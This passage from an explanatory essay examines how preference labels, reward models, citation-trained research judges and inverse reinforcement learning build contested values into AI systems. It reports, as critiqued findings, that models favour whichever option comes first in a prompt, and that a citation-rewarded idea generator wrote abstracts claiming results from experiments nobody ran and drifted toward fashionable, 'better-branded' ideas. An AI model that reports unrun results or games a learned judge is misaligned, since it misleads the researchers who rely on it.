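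Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. They drew groups from the American participants, found each group's favourite model, and checked how much other people liked it. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have seen no problem with an all-White group of raters.

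No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. When one of the four answers on offer came from the most popular model, Americans rated that answer highest only 45% of the time. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another answer most of the time.

Participants also tended to give higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question, and they gave refusals lower scores. These features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so they can't account for most of the disagreement. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the models' answers were limited to about 50 words. The models are now old, so the rankings are of historical interest, but the differences between people don't come from those particular models.

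### Facts and verdicts

The wording of the question also affects labels. Suppose a developer wants a model that finds violations of a rule. Raters could say whether each item breaks the rule, or they could say whether it has the features the rule forbids, and a computer could apply the rule to their answers. The second method seems more objective, and logically the two should give the same result.

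For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four rules, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features. The dress code, for example, banned outfits that showed a lot of skin, had text or images on them, or included short shorts or a short skirt. The other rules covered school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. The researchers selected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule.

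Twenty people saw each item with the rule, said whether the item broke the rule, and then said which features the item had. Another twenty never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted an answer from this second group as a violation if the person reported a forbidden feature.

Under all four rules, the answers of people who judged only features counted as violations more often than the other group's. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals whose features people had disagreed about, they differed significantly on 63.3%.

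People who saw the rule reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the difference does not seem to arise only because three questions give people three chances to say yes. The researchers also told a third group about the setting without showing them the rule, to test whether knowing what the judgment was for explained the difference, since an outfit may look more revealing if one imagines it in an office. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Asking about features before the verdict made no significant difference, nor did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

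Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm them. This amounts to a higher decision threshold. A rater who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short will call it short if both kinds of error seem equally bad, but won't call it a violation if a false accusation seems three times as bad as a missed violation. The experiment did not measure how people weighed the errors, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the direction of the results.

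The researchers also trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from adding random errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For the forum comments, training on verdicts about the rule instead of feature labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by about 2.1%. A moderation system trained on feature labels would punish people whom human moderators would have let off. More feature labels wouldn't correct this, because the raters still wouldn't be judging whether the rule was broken.

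The gap may be a different size in other data. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap is probably smaller among ordinary photographs, most of which are clear cases. All the participants came from one crowdwork platform. People's verdicts are the right standard only for someone who wants to reproduce them. A school that wants strict enforcement might prefer the labels based on features, but it should choose them knowing that they are stricter than people's verdicts.

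Later research found that labels can change even when the question stays the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone had the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. When both labels appeared on one screen, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they labeled all their tweets for hate speech first and then went through them again for offensive language, they marked 33.5% as hate speech. Models trained on labels from the different layouts classified some of the same new tweets differently.

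Language models are even more sensitive to such details. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets with 12 designs, which varied the order of the questions, the number of tweets in each prompt and whether the model had to state its confidence. Most of the models gave almost the same labels when the researchers repeated a design. Across designs, however, the share of tweets labeled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 points for people across the five layouts. This comparison is only approximate because the designs differed from the layouts. The share labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Checking only whether a model repeated its own labels would not have revealed this variation.

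Models also differ in whether they separate a prediction from a recommendation. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified people from different demographic groups and asked which person was likely to do better, for example by getting a job interview, and which person should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated the two people equally far more often when asked who should do better. GPT-5.5 showed no such shift. When the models had to pick one person, all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. Developers who use a model as a rater therefore need to show it each pair in both orders, or the reward model will learn from the order as well as from the answers.

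### Values that no rater chose

Developers usually build a reward model by adjusting an existing language model to produce scores. That language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and this text is a source of values that even careful rules for raters do not change.

Christian and colleagues investigated how much of the original model remains in those scores by examining ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They asked 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded how each reward model scored a large set of possible answers. These answers came from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary lists words for agency, or individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and words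 for communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "family".

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference was moderate. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they favoured agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

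The same split appeared in Gemma and Llama themselves, including the versions that had only been through pretraining. It therefore probably comes from the text that Google and Meta used at that stage, or from other choices they made then, rather than from the different developers and data behind the reward models. The study compared finished models and did not examine the text, so it doesn't show whether the text or another choice was responsible.

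The researchers also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, more comparisons reduced the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to offset most of it. A company could realistically collect that many, since Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 has about 160,000 comparisons and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2.

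Training on more comparisons may not always remove the values a reward model inherits from the language model it was built on. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. Reward models that another group had built on Llama and Gemma still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. But that group's training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues note that it may have preserved the original model's values as well. The gap therefore doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few with the usual method.

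The training experiments covered only one pair of values, and other differences between models might take more data to remove. The experiments also used small models and one-word answers, which are very unlike ordinary conversation. Some of the same researchers had earlier found similar patterns in slightly longer answers. Among the original models, the difference between the Llama and Gemma families generally grew with model size, so it is unlikely to be specific to small models.

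A chatbot can inherit these leanings twice, because the training formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward model's scores. Suppose the starting model answers "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40% of the time, and raters are evenly split between the two. A reward model that reflected only their votes would score both words equally, and the chatbot would still answer "freedom" 60% of the time. If the reward model has kept a score gap of 0.4 in favour of "freedom" from its own pretraining, then with β = 5 the chatbot will answer "freedom" 92% of the time.

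## AI judges of research trained on publication and citation records

Editors, reviewers and funders decide which research ideas deserve attention, usually with no right answer to check their decisions against. AI systems can now produce ideas far faster than people can assess them, so several groups tried in 2026 to train models to make these decisions too. They call this ability scientific taste. Like Franglen at St George's, they want the model to judge as past decision makers did, and they openly use a field's publication or citation record as the standard for a good idea.

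### Citations as the answer key

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, matching papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They labeled the paper with more citations in each pair as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 80 would not.

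They then trained a language model, the judge, to read both titles and abstracts, reason in writing and predict which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a large general model, scored 81.6% without this training.

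The judge did as well on papers from 2025, which appeared after its training examples. Its choices also matched reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference in 88.5% of pairs, although that test mostly compared papers that reviewers had scored very high with papers they had scored very low. Training improved the judge's predictions even when both papers had links to the same computer scientist, so it must have learned more than which authors are famous.

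But the model can also succeed by recognizing prestige. Given Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper about a tool for extracting information from text, it correctly chose the Gemini report, partly on the grounds that Google's AI reports attract media attention and many citations. That attention helps predict citations, but it is poor evidence that the research is better.

### Journal tiers as the answer key

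Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on the prestige of the journals that published the research. Experts in each of eight social sciences sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120–150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. The researchers trained models to predict the tier from the pitch and tested them on articles published after June 2025.

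The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. The researchers studied management most closely, with 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%:

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading general models (March 2026) | 31.1% |

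The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. Each pitch had about three ratings, so a majority could be two people.

Accuracy here means matching the tier of the journal that published the article, so an expert who gives top marks to a brilliant idea from a bottom-tier journal makes an error by this measure. The experts rated the quality of each idea, while the trained model had learned from 4,479 examples which pitches ended up in which tier. The result shows that the model can reproduce the journals' sorting better than editors can from a short pitch, but not that it is better at recognizing good ideas.

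Judges who put ideas in the right order but draw the lines between tiers in different places also score lower on this measure. The experts hardly agreed on tiers, but they agreed moderately on which ideas were better. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When models only had to compare two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The gap was 24 points when the same two models had to name the tier. Much of what training added may therefore be knowledge of where the field draws its lines, like the different thresholds at East and West.

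Gong and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge of ideas could not score 100%, because a strong idea may end up in a minor journal if the study was poor, and a modest one may reach a top journal if the study was excellent. They argue that this noise affects every judge equally, so comparisons between judges remain fair. The argument holds for luck, but not if top journals consistently favour certain topics or ways of framing a question. A model trained on their choices would then learn that preference, which would give it an advantage over an expert who ignores it.

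### Which record to learn from

Gong and colleagues object to judging research by citations because citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Reviewers also can't see future citations when they decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues see publication as a record of the gatekeeping decision itself.

The data show where each article was published, but not which journals rejected it first or whether its authors ever submitted it to a better one. The experts' journal tiers are also not independent of citations, because in seven of the eight fields the researchers checked them against other evidence of journal quality, including how often other papers cite each journal's articles.

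The case for citations is that a few reviewers can easily be wrong, while citations reflect which work a whole field builds on over time. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReviewGuard*, using 2,365 AI papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. They first trained a model on reviews and reviewers' ratings, then trained it further with a reward based on citations. Among the 1,000 most-cited papers, the reviewers' original ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with citations. The model trained on reviews reached 0.68, and the citation reward raised this to 0.78. These figures are hard to generalize because the papers were selected by their later citations, and the final model's correlation across all 2,365 papers was 0.61. The data also leave out rejected papers that were never published elsewhere.

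The reward shows what such a model learns to value. It turns a paper's citation count, c, into a target rating:

target = c/5, up to a maximum of 10.

Apart from a bonus for recognizing papers with more than 150 citations, the reward is

10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|.

A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4. The model's reward is 10 if it rates the paper 4 but 2.8 if it rates it 8. The formula is the same for every field and year, so the model learns to give a low rating to a sound paper in a small field. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may partly reflect popularity, and they tested the model against citation ranks within each field and year.

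Publication and citation records reflect different qualities in a paper. *Merit or networks?* (Li, 2026) used the economics evaluator from the journal-tier study, which Ning Li had also worked on, to score the ideas in 6,208 working papers from 2010–2015. It used a separate score for execution, which covered qualities such as the writing, the methods and the robustness of the results. Execution was about twice as strongly associated with publication in a leading journal as the idea score was, and about five times as strongly associated with citations. Li concludes that the evaluator captures what top journals accept more than what other researchers cite. A developer who chooses one of these labels is therefore choosing a standard of success, as the invented college was when it chose between admissions and graduation.

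### Pooling many noisy judgments

The best argument for learning from publication records is that they are more reliable than individual reviewers. Reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict across 48 earlier studies of peer review cited by Gong and colleagues. Yet a field's journals, which combine thousands of such judgments over decades, sort papers fairly consistently. A model trained on the results can learn what the judgments have in common, because individual errors tend to cancel out across many decisions.

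Pooling reviewers' judgments removes disagreement whether or not the majority is right. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of picking the better of two papers, and their errors are independent, a majority of three reviewers is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if reviewers share a taste for conventional work, so that each has a 60% chance of picking a conventional paper over a better, unconventional one, a majority of 101 will pick the worse paper 98% of the time.

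Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit known biases towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. They propose using the models only for triage, to fast-track or quickly reject the papers a model is most confident about and leave the rest to human reviewers. The models' confidence is informative, since the 10% of predictions in which they were most confident matched the journal's tier 94.6% of the time on average. But a model will be most confident where journals' choices were most regular, whether because the ideas were clearly good or because editors shared a habit. Where editors shared a habit, triage would automatically apply it in the cases where it is strongest.

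Some of the disagreement that pooling removes may also come from differences in values. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the preferences of seven quantum-algorithm researchers, using 15 comparisons from each. Its system scores proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and then estimates how much weight each researcher gives each criterion. One proposal might score two points higher than another on novelty and two points lower on generality. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality would prefer it, and one who does the reverse would reject it, even though they agree on every score. Fan and colleagues found researchers with opposite preferences about the same pairs. Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but a model trained on pooled choices would learn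 whichever weighting was more common and treat the other as error.

### Merit, connections and a circular test

Li wanted to find out whether economics journals reward good ideas or good connections, which required a measure of an idea's quality that didn't depend on who had it. The evaluator seemed suitable because it reads pitches without the authors' names. Authors counted as connected if, for example, they had thanked journal editors in earlier papers, written with people close to editors, or worked at prestigious institutions.

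Among papers whose ideas the evaluator rated "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached one of the five most prestigious journals, compared with 14.1% of those by the best-connected authors. Among papers with "exceptional" ideas, the figures were 16.8% and 39.5%. These gaps suggest that models trained on journal tiers learn from labels that reflect connections as well as ideas. This also complicates the study's own findings, because its measure of merit comes from a model trained on the same kind of label.

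Li distinguishes leakage from circularity. Leakage means that some of the papers were in the evaluator's training data. Only 42 of the 6,208 were affected, and removing them made little difference. Circularity remains even without any overlap, because the evaluator learned what a good idea looks like from journals' past choices, and the study then uses it to assess journals' choices.

A model can learn journals' preference for connected authors even when names are removed from the papers. Suppose there are 200 equally good papers, 100 about taxes and 100 about housing. Connected authors wrote 80 of the tax papers and 20 of the housing papers. Top journals accept 40% of papers by connected authors and 10% of the others, whatever the topic, so they accept 34 tax papers and 16 housing papers. A model that sees only the topic will learn to score tax papers at 34% and housing papers at 16%. The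 average score is then about 30% for connected authors and 20% for unconnected ones, so connected authors appear to have better ideas even though the papers are equally good.

In Li's data, papers by the best-connected authors scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than papers by unconnected authors. To check how much circularity mattered, Li repeated the analysis with scores from a general language model not trained to predict journal placement. Connected authors' papers still scored higher, by a somewhat smaller margin. Among the third of papers that this model scored lowest, 16.7% of those by the best-connected authors reached a top-five journal, compared with 3.7% of those by unconnected authors. The advantage of being connected is therefore unlikely to come only from the evaluator's training.

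The check can't remove every trace of prestige, because a general model may have learned what prestigious research looks like from its pretraining text. The remaining advantage may not be favouritism, since an editor who knows an author may have good reason to expect a strong revision. Li found that papers whose authors had thanked editors also collected more citations.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

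People can ignore a judge that only predicts citations, but Tong and colleagues also used one to train a second model, which proposes research ideas. They chose a smaller judge that had scored 77.3% on the main test. The second model reads a highly cited recent paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. For each of the 28 possible pairs, the judge predicts which idea would get more citations. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, and training makes the model more likely to propose ideas like the winners.

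Suppose four of the eight ideas follow a fashionable approach and four are unusual. The judge picks the fashionable idea in 60% of comparisons between the two types, and is equally likely to pick either idea when both are the same type. The average reward is then 0.56 for a fashionable idea and 0.44 for an unusual one. This difference stays the same as unusual ideas become rarer, so training keeps reducing their share until they have almost disappeared. A penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect, but Tong and colleagues set it thirty times lower than when they trained the judge. A record in which fashionable ideas won 60% of the time can therefore produce a model that proposes little else.

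After training, the larger of the two models produced ideas that beat the original model's ideas 81.5% of the time. Three other language models picked the winners by predicting which idea would get more citations. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked, so the test shows only that language models usually predicted more citations for them. The abstracts in the published examples report successful results from experiments that nobody had run. When a judge without the citation training supplied the reward, the win rate was still 73.0%, so much of the improvement did not depend on the 720,341 training pairs.

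One example began with a paper about financial reasoning. The original model proposed a system that would notice missing data and ask for it, while the trained model proposed "MarketFlow", which would keep adapting to live markets. All three evaluators preferred MarketFlow. One cited its "alignment with current research trends", and another praised its "trending, scalable methodologies". In another example, an evaluator described the trained model's idea as "better-branded". These qualities may well attract citations, but they are weak evidence that an idea is worth pursuing.

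What later papers write about a study can also be more informative than how often they cite it. In *EchoReview*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer on what papers wrote about the work they cited. These passages can reveal problems that appear only once people use a method, such as failure at a larger scale. More than half of the weaknesses the AI reviewer raised were ones the original human reviewers had not mentioned, although the comparison did not establish how many were real. Zhang and colleagues warn that citations also reflect prestige, geography and gender, and that AI reviewers trained on them could converge on dominant paradigms and undervalue unconventional work.

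Tong and colleagues did not test this warning. They measured how often the new ideas won but not how varied they were, and they leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work. The reward gives good reason to expect a narrower range of ideas, but this has not yet been observed. If researchers followed the model's suggestions and cited each other's papers, the next judge would learn from those citations, much as the patrol in North kept adding to the records that had sent it there.

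### A standard tied to experimental results

Some research choices can be checked against results instead of a field's past preferences. Gong and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest where this is possible, as when a computer runs code against tests or verifies a proof. A similar test of research judgment could have a model choose experiments for an open-ended AI research task, have a separate program run them, and score the model on how much computing power it needs to reach a given result. An experiment that sounds impressive but leads nowhere would waste computing power, so a model couldn't do well just by choosing what is fashionable.

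The general models did little better than chance at sorting management pitches, but they might still do well on such a test, because choosing research that works is a different task from reproducing a field's journal rankings.

The test would also contain value judgments, because somebody would have to choose the tasks and decide to measure success by computing power saved. It would need experiments that give clear results soon enough to score, which many questions in management or sociology don't allow. It would measure how well a model pursues a goal that someone else has set, but editors and funders also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

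## Working back from decisions to the values behind them

Someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Paul Samuelson developed it in the 1930s and 1940s to study consumers, assuming that people choose what suits them best. Researchers now use similar reasoning to infer the values behind driving, welfare programmes and chatbot ratings.

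Knowing the values behind a decision is more useful than being able to copy it. A model of past admissions predicts what the college's tutors would do with familiar applicants in familiar circumstances. If the college knew how the tutors weighed admitting a student who fails against rejecting one who would have graduated, it could also predict what they would do in new circumstances, and decide whether it agreed with them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily and steadily that past data can't show directly what a tax cut would do. Economists used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated their choices under lower taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more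 revenue from cars and cut emissions.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for each step a person or machine might take, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem: given what someone does, find a reward under which doing it is best. The total to compare is

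r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A reward explains the behaviour if nothing else the person could have done would have earned a higher expected total.

Far too many rewards pass this test. If every step earns the same reward, whether 0 or 5, then whatever the person did was as good as anything else. Ng and Russell therefore picked the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes constant rewards, but there is no particular reason why people's real values should have the widest margin.

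Later methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. A constant reward then predicts random choices, so a driver who takes the same route every day rules it out. But different rewards can still fit the same choices. Suppose the driver can get to work through a park or along a motorway. Arriving is worth 8 to her and the scenery in the park is worth 2, so the park route earns 10 and the motorway 8. Now add 10 to the reward for entering the park and subtract 10 for leaving it. The totals are still 10 and 8, so her choices fit this reward equally well. A self-driving car that learned the new reward would take her to work by the right route. But if the car could end the trip anywhere, it would stop in the park, which now earns 12.

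The general form of this change is

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ can give any number to each state, such as being in the park. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard proof that behaviour alone can never settle Φ, even if the analyst knows γ and how every action changes the world.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what people want from a route, and improved the quality of Google Maps' recommendations by 16–24%. A route planner can use any reward that leads to good routes. But someone who wants to know what a decision maker cared about needs the reward that matches those values.

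### Whom a welfare programme favoured

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for inferring the values behind decisions that rank people for a scarce benefit. They tried it on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about 197 pesos a month, then worth around $20. Officials ranked households by a poverty score, which put indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. The higher ranking could mean that officials cared more about indigenous households, or that these households had more to gain.

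The first step is to estimate how much each household gains. Officials had introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 only in 2000, so the researchers could compare the two groups in 1999. The payments raised household consumption by about 16% on average and slightly reduced the number of days young children were ill, but had little effect on school attendance. The gains varied widely, and consumption rose much more in indigenous households.

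The second step is to find the values that would make the ranking sensible. In simplified form, the value of helping a household is

w × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling + a).

Here w is the household's welfare weight, or how much a benefit to it counts relative to the same benefit to another household. Each b is how much the programme values one kind of gain, and a is the value of making the payment whatever its effects. The method finds the numbers that make the actual ranking most probable. For any two households, it uses the same logistic formula as a reward model, with these values in place of scores.

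A simpler case shows why the gains matter so much. Suppose a programme has only one kind of benefit, and ranks households from hill villages above households from valley villages 73% of the time. By the logistic formula, helping a hill household must be worth 1 more. If a valley household gains 2 and has a weight of 1, helping it is worth 2, so helping a hill household must be worth 3. The weight that this implies depends on how much hill households gain:

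| Gain to a hill household | Implied weight | What the same ranking means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | The programme favours hill households |
| 3 | 1 | It treats both groups equally |
| 4 | 0.75 | It favours valley households |

PROGRESA resembled the last row. Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implied a welfare weight 17.4% lower for indigenous households, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.5% to 4.2% lower. (These figures are logarithmic, and the exact difference is about 16%.) On their scale, the score had raised indigenous households by 0.6. If the programme had given every household the same weight and kept its other values, it would have raised them by 2.0. An audit that compared only the groups' rankings would have found favouritism towards indigenous households.

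The sign of this result is less certain than its size suggests. The main estimate treats a 10% rise in consumption as equally valuable to every household. The implied weight for indigenous households became positive when the researchers measured gains in pesos instead of percentages, and also when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases the weight was still smaller, relative to the programme's other priorities, than the ranking alone would suggest. The claim that larger gains explain much of the priority indigenous households received is therefore safer than the claim that the programme valued those households less.

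Björkegren and colleagues list three requirements for using the method:

1. There must be estimates of how much different people gain, ideally from a pilot that chose participants at random.
2. Someone must specify which outcomes and which personal characteristics the decision maker might have cared about.
3. There must be enough data, and enough variation in the gains. If every household gained the same amount, the ranking could not show how much the programme cared about gains.

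The second requirement involves the most judgment. At least one characteristic must affect how much people gain without affecting how much weight the programme gives them. Björkegren and colleagues assumed, for example, that the weight PROGRESA gave a household did not depend on how many women aged 20–34 lived there, although this number helped to predict the household's gains. Without such an assumption, the weights alone could explain any ranking, because the programme might have ignored the effects of its payments and simply given more weight to the households it ranked higher. An analyst who isn't willing to make the assumption can instead fix some of the values, for example by giving every household the same weight, and estimate the rest.

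VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that campaigners could run such "value audits" without officials' permission, and it includes university admissions among the possible uses. The invented college would have to change the method slightly. It wants students who will do well, and they are not necessarily the ones who would gain most from a place, so it would replace gains with predicted outcomes. Those outcomes are hard to estimate because the college's labels are selective.

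The weights may also not describe what the officials valued. Officials designed the poverty score to identify poor households, before the experiment had measured anyone's gains. If they assumed that all households would gain equally, they may have meant to favour indigenous ones without knowing how far the ranking fell short. Björkegren and colleagues accept this, and claim only to find values that are consistent with a policy. They suggest that policymakers who dislike the implied weights can change the policy, which is a good use of the method even if nobody ever held those values.

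### A strict tutor or a mistaken one

The same difficulty arises with a single decision. Suppose the college rejected an applicant whose true chance of graduating was 0.6. A strict tutor might know this and still reject the applicant because he thinks admitting a student who fails is three times as bad as rejecting one who would have graduated, which makes his threshold 0.75. A mistaken tutor might think the two errors equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5, but wrongly believe that the applicant's chance was one in three.

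More files won't necessarily show which tutor made the decisions. Suppose the mistaken tutor always thinks the odds of success are a third of what they really are. A chance of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which he takes to be 0.5 to 1. He admits people when he thinks their odds are better than even, so he admits those whose true odds are better than 3 to 1, which is a chance above 0.75. The strict tutor admits the same people. Their files would be identical however many applicants they judged, even though the strict tutor has unusual values and the mistaken tutor has false beliefs.

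Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises for any behaviour. They model a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs and turns the reward into behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward entirely.

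Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three need hardly anything more:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
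- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person values the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of almost the same length. If the sensible explanation describes a tutor who wants students to graduate and usually judges them well, the reversed one describes a tutor who wants them to fail and usually judges them badly.

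The proof that the three absurd explanations are among the simplest assumes only a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that sensible explanations are more complex, and present this as a conjecture. But the mirror image alone shows that simplicity can't settle what someone values. They also point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Anyone who infers values from data has to make similar assumptions, and choosing them is partly a value judgment.

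### When the assumed model of people is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of how values lead to behaviour and hope it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how inaccurate the usual models can be before the inferred values are wrong too. One model assumes that people always choose the best action, and the values inferred with it are reliable only if that is exactly true. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often, according to a particular formula. This assumption can be much less exact, because the inferred reward still recommends the right actions as long as people choose the best action more often than any other, even if their other choices don't follow the formula.

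Both models can get a person's values wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose a student takes a job worth 100 to her now instead of a course that would pay off in a year. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 will conclude that the payoff is worth less than 111 to her, because 0.9 × 111 is about 100. If she is actually impatient, with a γ of 0.6, the payoff could be worth 150 to her, in which case the analyst has mistaken her impatience for a low opinion of education.

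These results concern whether the inferred reward leads to exactly the right behaviour, not how much harm a small error does. Later work disagrees about that harm, at least in emphasis. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that when actions can vary continuously, as with steering, it is always possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values the method gets badly wrong. However, this person's behaviour has to be odd at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

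The good news requires an extra condition, which is roughly that making an option better never makes people turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues then proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but in simulated tasks and a moon-landing game with real players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

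This is reassuring for someone who already has a good model of people, but it is hard to know whether a model is good. The error on the right-hand side is how badly the model would predict people's decisions if it were given their true values. A good fit to past decisions doesn't show that this error is small. A model that assumes people's beliefs are accurate fits the mistaken tutor's files perfectly, but only by attributing the strict tutor's values to him.

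The same problem affects the preference data behind chatbots. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that raters don't always look closely, and may have habits such as choosing the longer answer. In its model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing answer A over answer B is

attention × (value of A − value of B) + habit.

If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.41. A may be better by 0.41 and everyone paid full attention, or it may be better by 0.82 and they paid half as much. The answers could also be equally good, with raters having a habit worth 0.41 in A's favour, or B could be better by 0.41, with a habit worth 0.82 in A's favour. Collecting more votes or training a larger reward model does not show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same votes.

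Missing information about people's circumstances has a similar effect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the data leave out. If nobody recorded that a station has no lift, a wheelchair user who never takes the train will seem to dislike trains.

### Evidence that can narrow the answer

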